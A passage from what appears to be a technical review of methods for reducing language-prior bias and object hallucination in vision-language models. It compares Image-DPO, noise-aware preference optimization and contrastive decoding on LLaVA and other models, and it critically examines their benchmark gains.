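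The model being trained helps create its own training data. It receives a photograph from an existing collection, suggests an edit or a new picture, and chooses an image-generation program to produce it. It then writes questions and answers about the result. Luo and colleagues corrupt each picture by blurring it, pixelating it, or editing its content.

Image-DPO trains a model to give an answer a lower probability when the picture has been edited or blurred than when it is clear and unedited. If an edit turns a green banana yellow, "green" becomes wrong, and lowering its probability teaches the model to check the colour. Blurring an ordinary yellow banana only weakens the evidence, so "yellow" remains the best guess. Lowering its probability anyway could make the model too reluctant to use a correct prior when a photograph is poor.

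The ViLP benchmark has two versions, one with a hint before each question (such as that violins usually have four strings) and one without. The table gives accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The Text-DPO baseline generates pictures and questions by the same process, but compares good and bad answers instead of good and bad pictures.

| Training | Unusual images, with hint (%) | Prior correct, with hint (%) | Unusual images, no hint (%) | Prior correct, no hint (%) |
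|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after the original model | 29.7 | 71.3 | 37.7 | 65.7 |
| Text-DPO | 31.3 | 71.7 | 37.8 | 65.7 |
| Image-DPO | 34.2 | 75.0 | 39.3 | 68.0 |

Accuracy improved both on images that contradict the prior and on images that agree with it. Weakening the prior alone would have helped on the first group and hurt on the second, so the model seems to have become better at using clear images. Exposure to corrupted images does not explain the gain, because Text-DPO with corrupted images scored only 31 per cent on the unusual images with a hint.

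The improvement is small, though. On the 600 questions with unusual images, the gain of 4.5 points with a hint amounts to 27 more correct answers, and the gain without a hint amounts to 10 more. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gained 2.8 points with the hint and 1.0 without it.

Cambrian-8B showed a much larger gain, from 8.7 to 20.8 per cent, but this result is harder to interpret. Before this training, the model failed to give the required one-word answer in 62 per cent of cases, and many of its longer replies were right. When Luo and colleagues allowed for these replies, the model's accuracy before training was 47.9 per cent. Learning to answer in one word could account for the whole improvement.

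LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, also rose from 31.1 to 32.3, and the share of its captions with an invented object fell from 49.1 to 45.0 per cent.

### Rejecting the answer a model gives blind

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, use the same image for the preferred and rejected answers and rely on the language prior to produce the rejected one. They have LLaVA-1.5-7B answer the question with the image hidden, then treat its answer as one to avoid when the image is present. They also hide the question to collect answers that describe irrelevant details. The questions and preferred answers come from RLAIF-V, an existing preference data set whose original pairs remain in the training mixture.

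Given a picture of a green banana, this method raises the probability of "green" and lowers that of "yellow", so it directly penalises the expected answer. Image-DPO does not use "yellow". It rewards sensitivity to the picture by raising the probability of "green" for the original picture relative to a corrupted one. Both differ from Chen and Li's Language Bias Penalty, which limits the probability of the preferred answer when there is no image, and from HalluVL-DPO, which mainly teaches a model to reject false premises.

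A blind answer is not always wrong. A model that says "brown" when asked about an unseen bear will often be right, and rejecting that answer would teach it something false. Zhang and colleagues call such pairs noise and reduce their effect by changing the DPO loss. If s is σ of the usual difference between the preferred and rejected answers, the new loss is

loss = (1 − s^q) / q

When q is close to 0, the loss is almost the same as DPO's −log s. When q is 1, the loss is 1 − s, which responds less to pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. For example, at s = 0.2 the gradient with respect to the difference is 0.8 under DPO but 0.16 with q at 1. The method sets q higher when the difference between the answers is small, because noisy pairs tended to have smaller differences in a hand-checked sample of 100.

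On the language-prior test of VLind-Bench, the main benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 0 per cent before training, 25.4 per cent after DPO on the original pairs and 44.0 per cent with the new data and loss. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 20.9, 21.2 and 25.1 per cent in the same three conditions. The smaller model still scored 40.9 per cent when each training batch used only one type of pair, which kept the amount of data equal to that of ordinary DPO.

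These scores are weaker evidence about priors than they appear. The smaller LLaVA's original score of zero reveals little about its prior, since the model had failed the preliminary tests in Lee and colleagues' study. The larger LLaVA started at 20.9 per cent, which matches its pass rate on all items in that study rather than the 42.0 per cent it scored on the items it had qualified for. Zhang and colleagues therefore probably left out the filtering that makes the benchmark informative. Their models may have improved partly by learning to judge whether statements are true.

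The blind answers also may not have caused the improvement. The smaller model scored 36.4 per cent on the language-prior test when only the blind answers were added to the original pairs. When only the answers to hidden questions were added, it scored 31.4 in one comparison and 41.4 in another, although the other three results are identical and both figures seem to describe the same model. If 41.4 is correct, the answers to hidden questions, which concern irrelevant details, reduced reliance on priors more than the blind answers, which were designed to reduce it.

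Hallucination also fell. Before training, 53.6 per cent of the smaller model's responses contained an invented object, compared with 32.0 per cent after DPO and 25.7 per cent with the new method. Its descriptions also mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present. But the main experiments cover only bias and hallucination, so they don't show whether the model now too often avoids an expected answer that is right, which is the most obvious risk of training it to reject its own guesses.

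### Subtracting the prior without retraining

Contrastive decoding adjusts the output of a trained model. At each step, the model scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the real image and once with a distorted or different one. The final score is (1 + α) times the first score minus α times the second. This makes a token less likely if it scores highly whatever the image shows. Suppose a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.50 and "green" 0.40 for a green banana, but 0.90 and 0.05 with an unrelated picture. With α at 1, the odds become (0.40/0.50)² × (0.90/0.05), or about 11.5 to 1 for "green". The same subtraction can also reverse an answer that relies correctly on the prior. In the dim snapshot described in the first section, the proper odds were 99 to 20 for "yellow" with the image and 99 to 1 without it. Contrastive decoding would change them to about 4 to 1 for "green".

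The choice of the second image affects the results. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* uses a different photograph and subtracts its predictions only where they clearly differ from those for the original image, which protects ordinary grammar. In long captions by LLaVA-1.5, the share with an invented object fell from 54.6 to 43.8 per cent. An older method that distorts the original image raised it to 59.8 per cent. Running the two images together took about 10 per cent longer. These tests use ordinary photographs, so they don't measure how often language priors override what counterfactual images show. In Lee and Hwang's test with misleading text, the older method raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy only from 32.1 to 33.5 per cent.

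### Stronger and newer models

None of these papers tests a model released in 2026. Contrastive decoding was tested on models as recent as Qwen2.5-VL, from early 2025, and VIG training on models as recent as Open-Qwen2VL, a small research model from the same year. The proxy method uses text backbones from 2024. Both preference methods rely mainly on LLaVA-1.5, which is now three years old.

The gains were often smaller on the stronger models tested. Cross-image contrastive decoding reduced the share of long captions with an invented object by 10.8 points in LLaVA-1.5 but by only 1.8 in Qwen2.5-VL. VIG training lowered the hallucination rate on MMHalBench by 8.5 points in LLaVA-1.5 7B and by 1.7 in Open-Qwen2VL. On VLind-Bench, noise-aware preference optimization beat DPO by 18.6 points in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model and by 3.9 in the larger one, although the larger model was trained for only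 one pass through the data and the smaller for four.

Newer models still make errors of this kind, but the corrections that worked on Qwen3.8-27B in *BaseRSI* used none of the losses described here.
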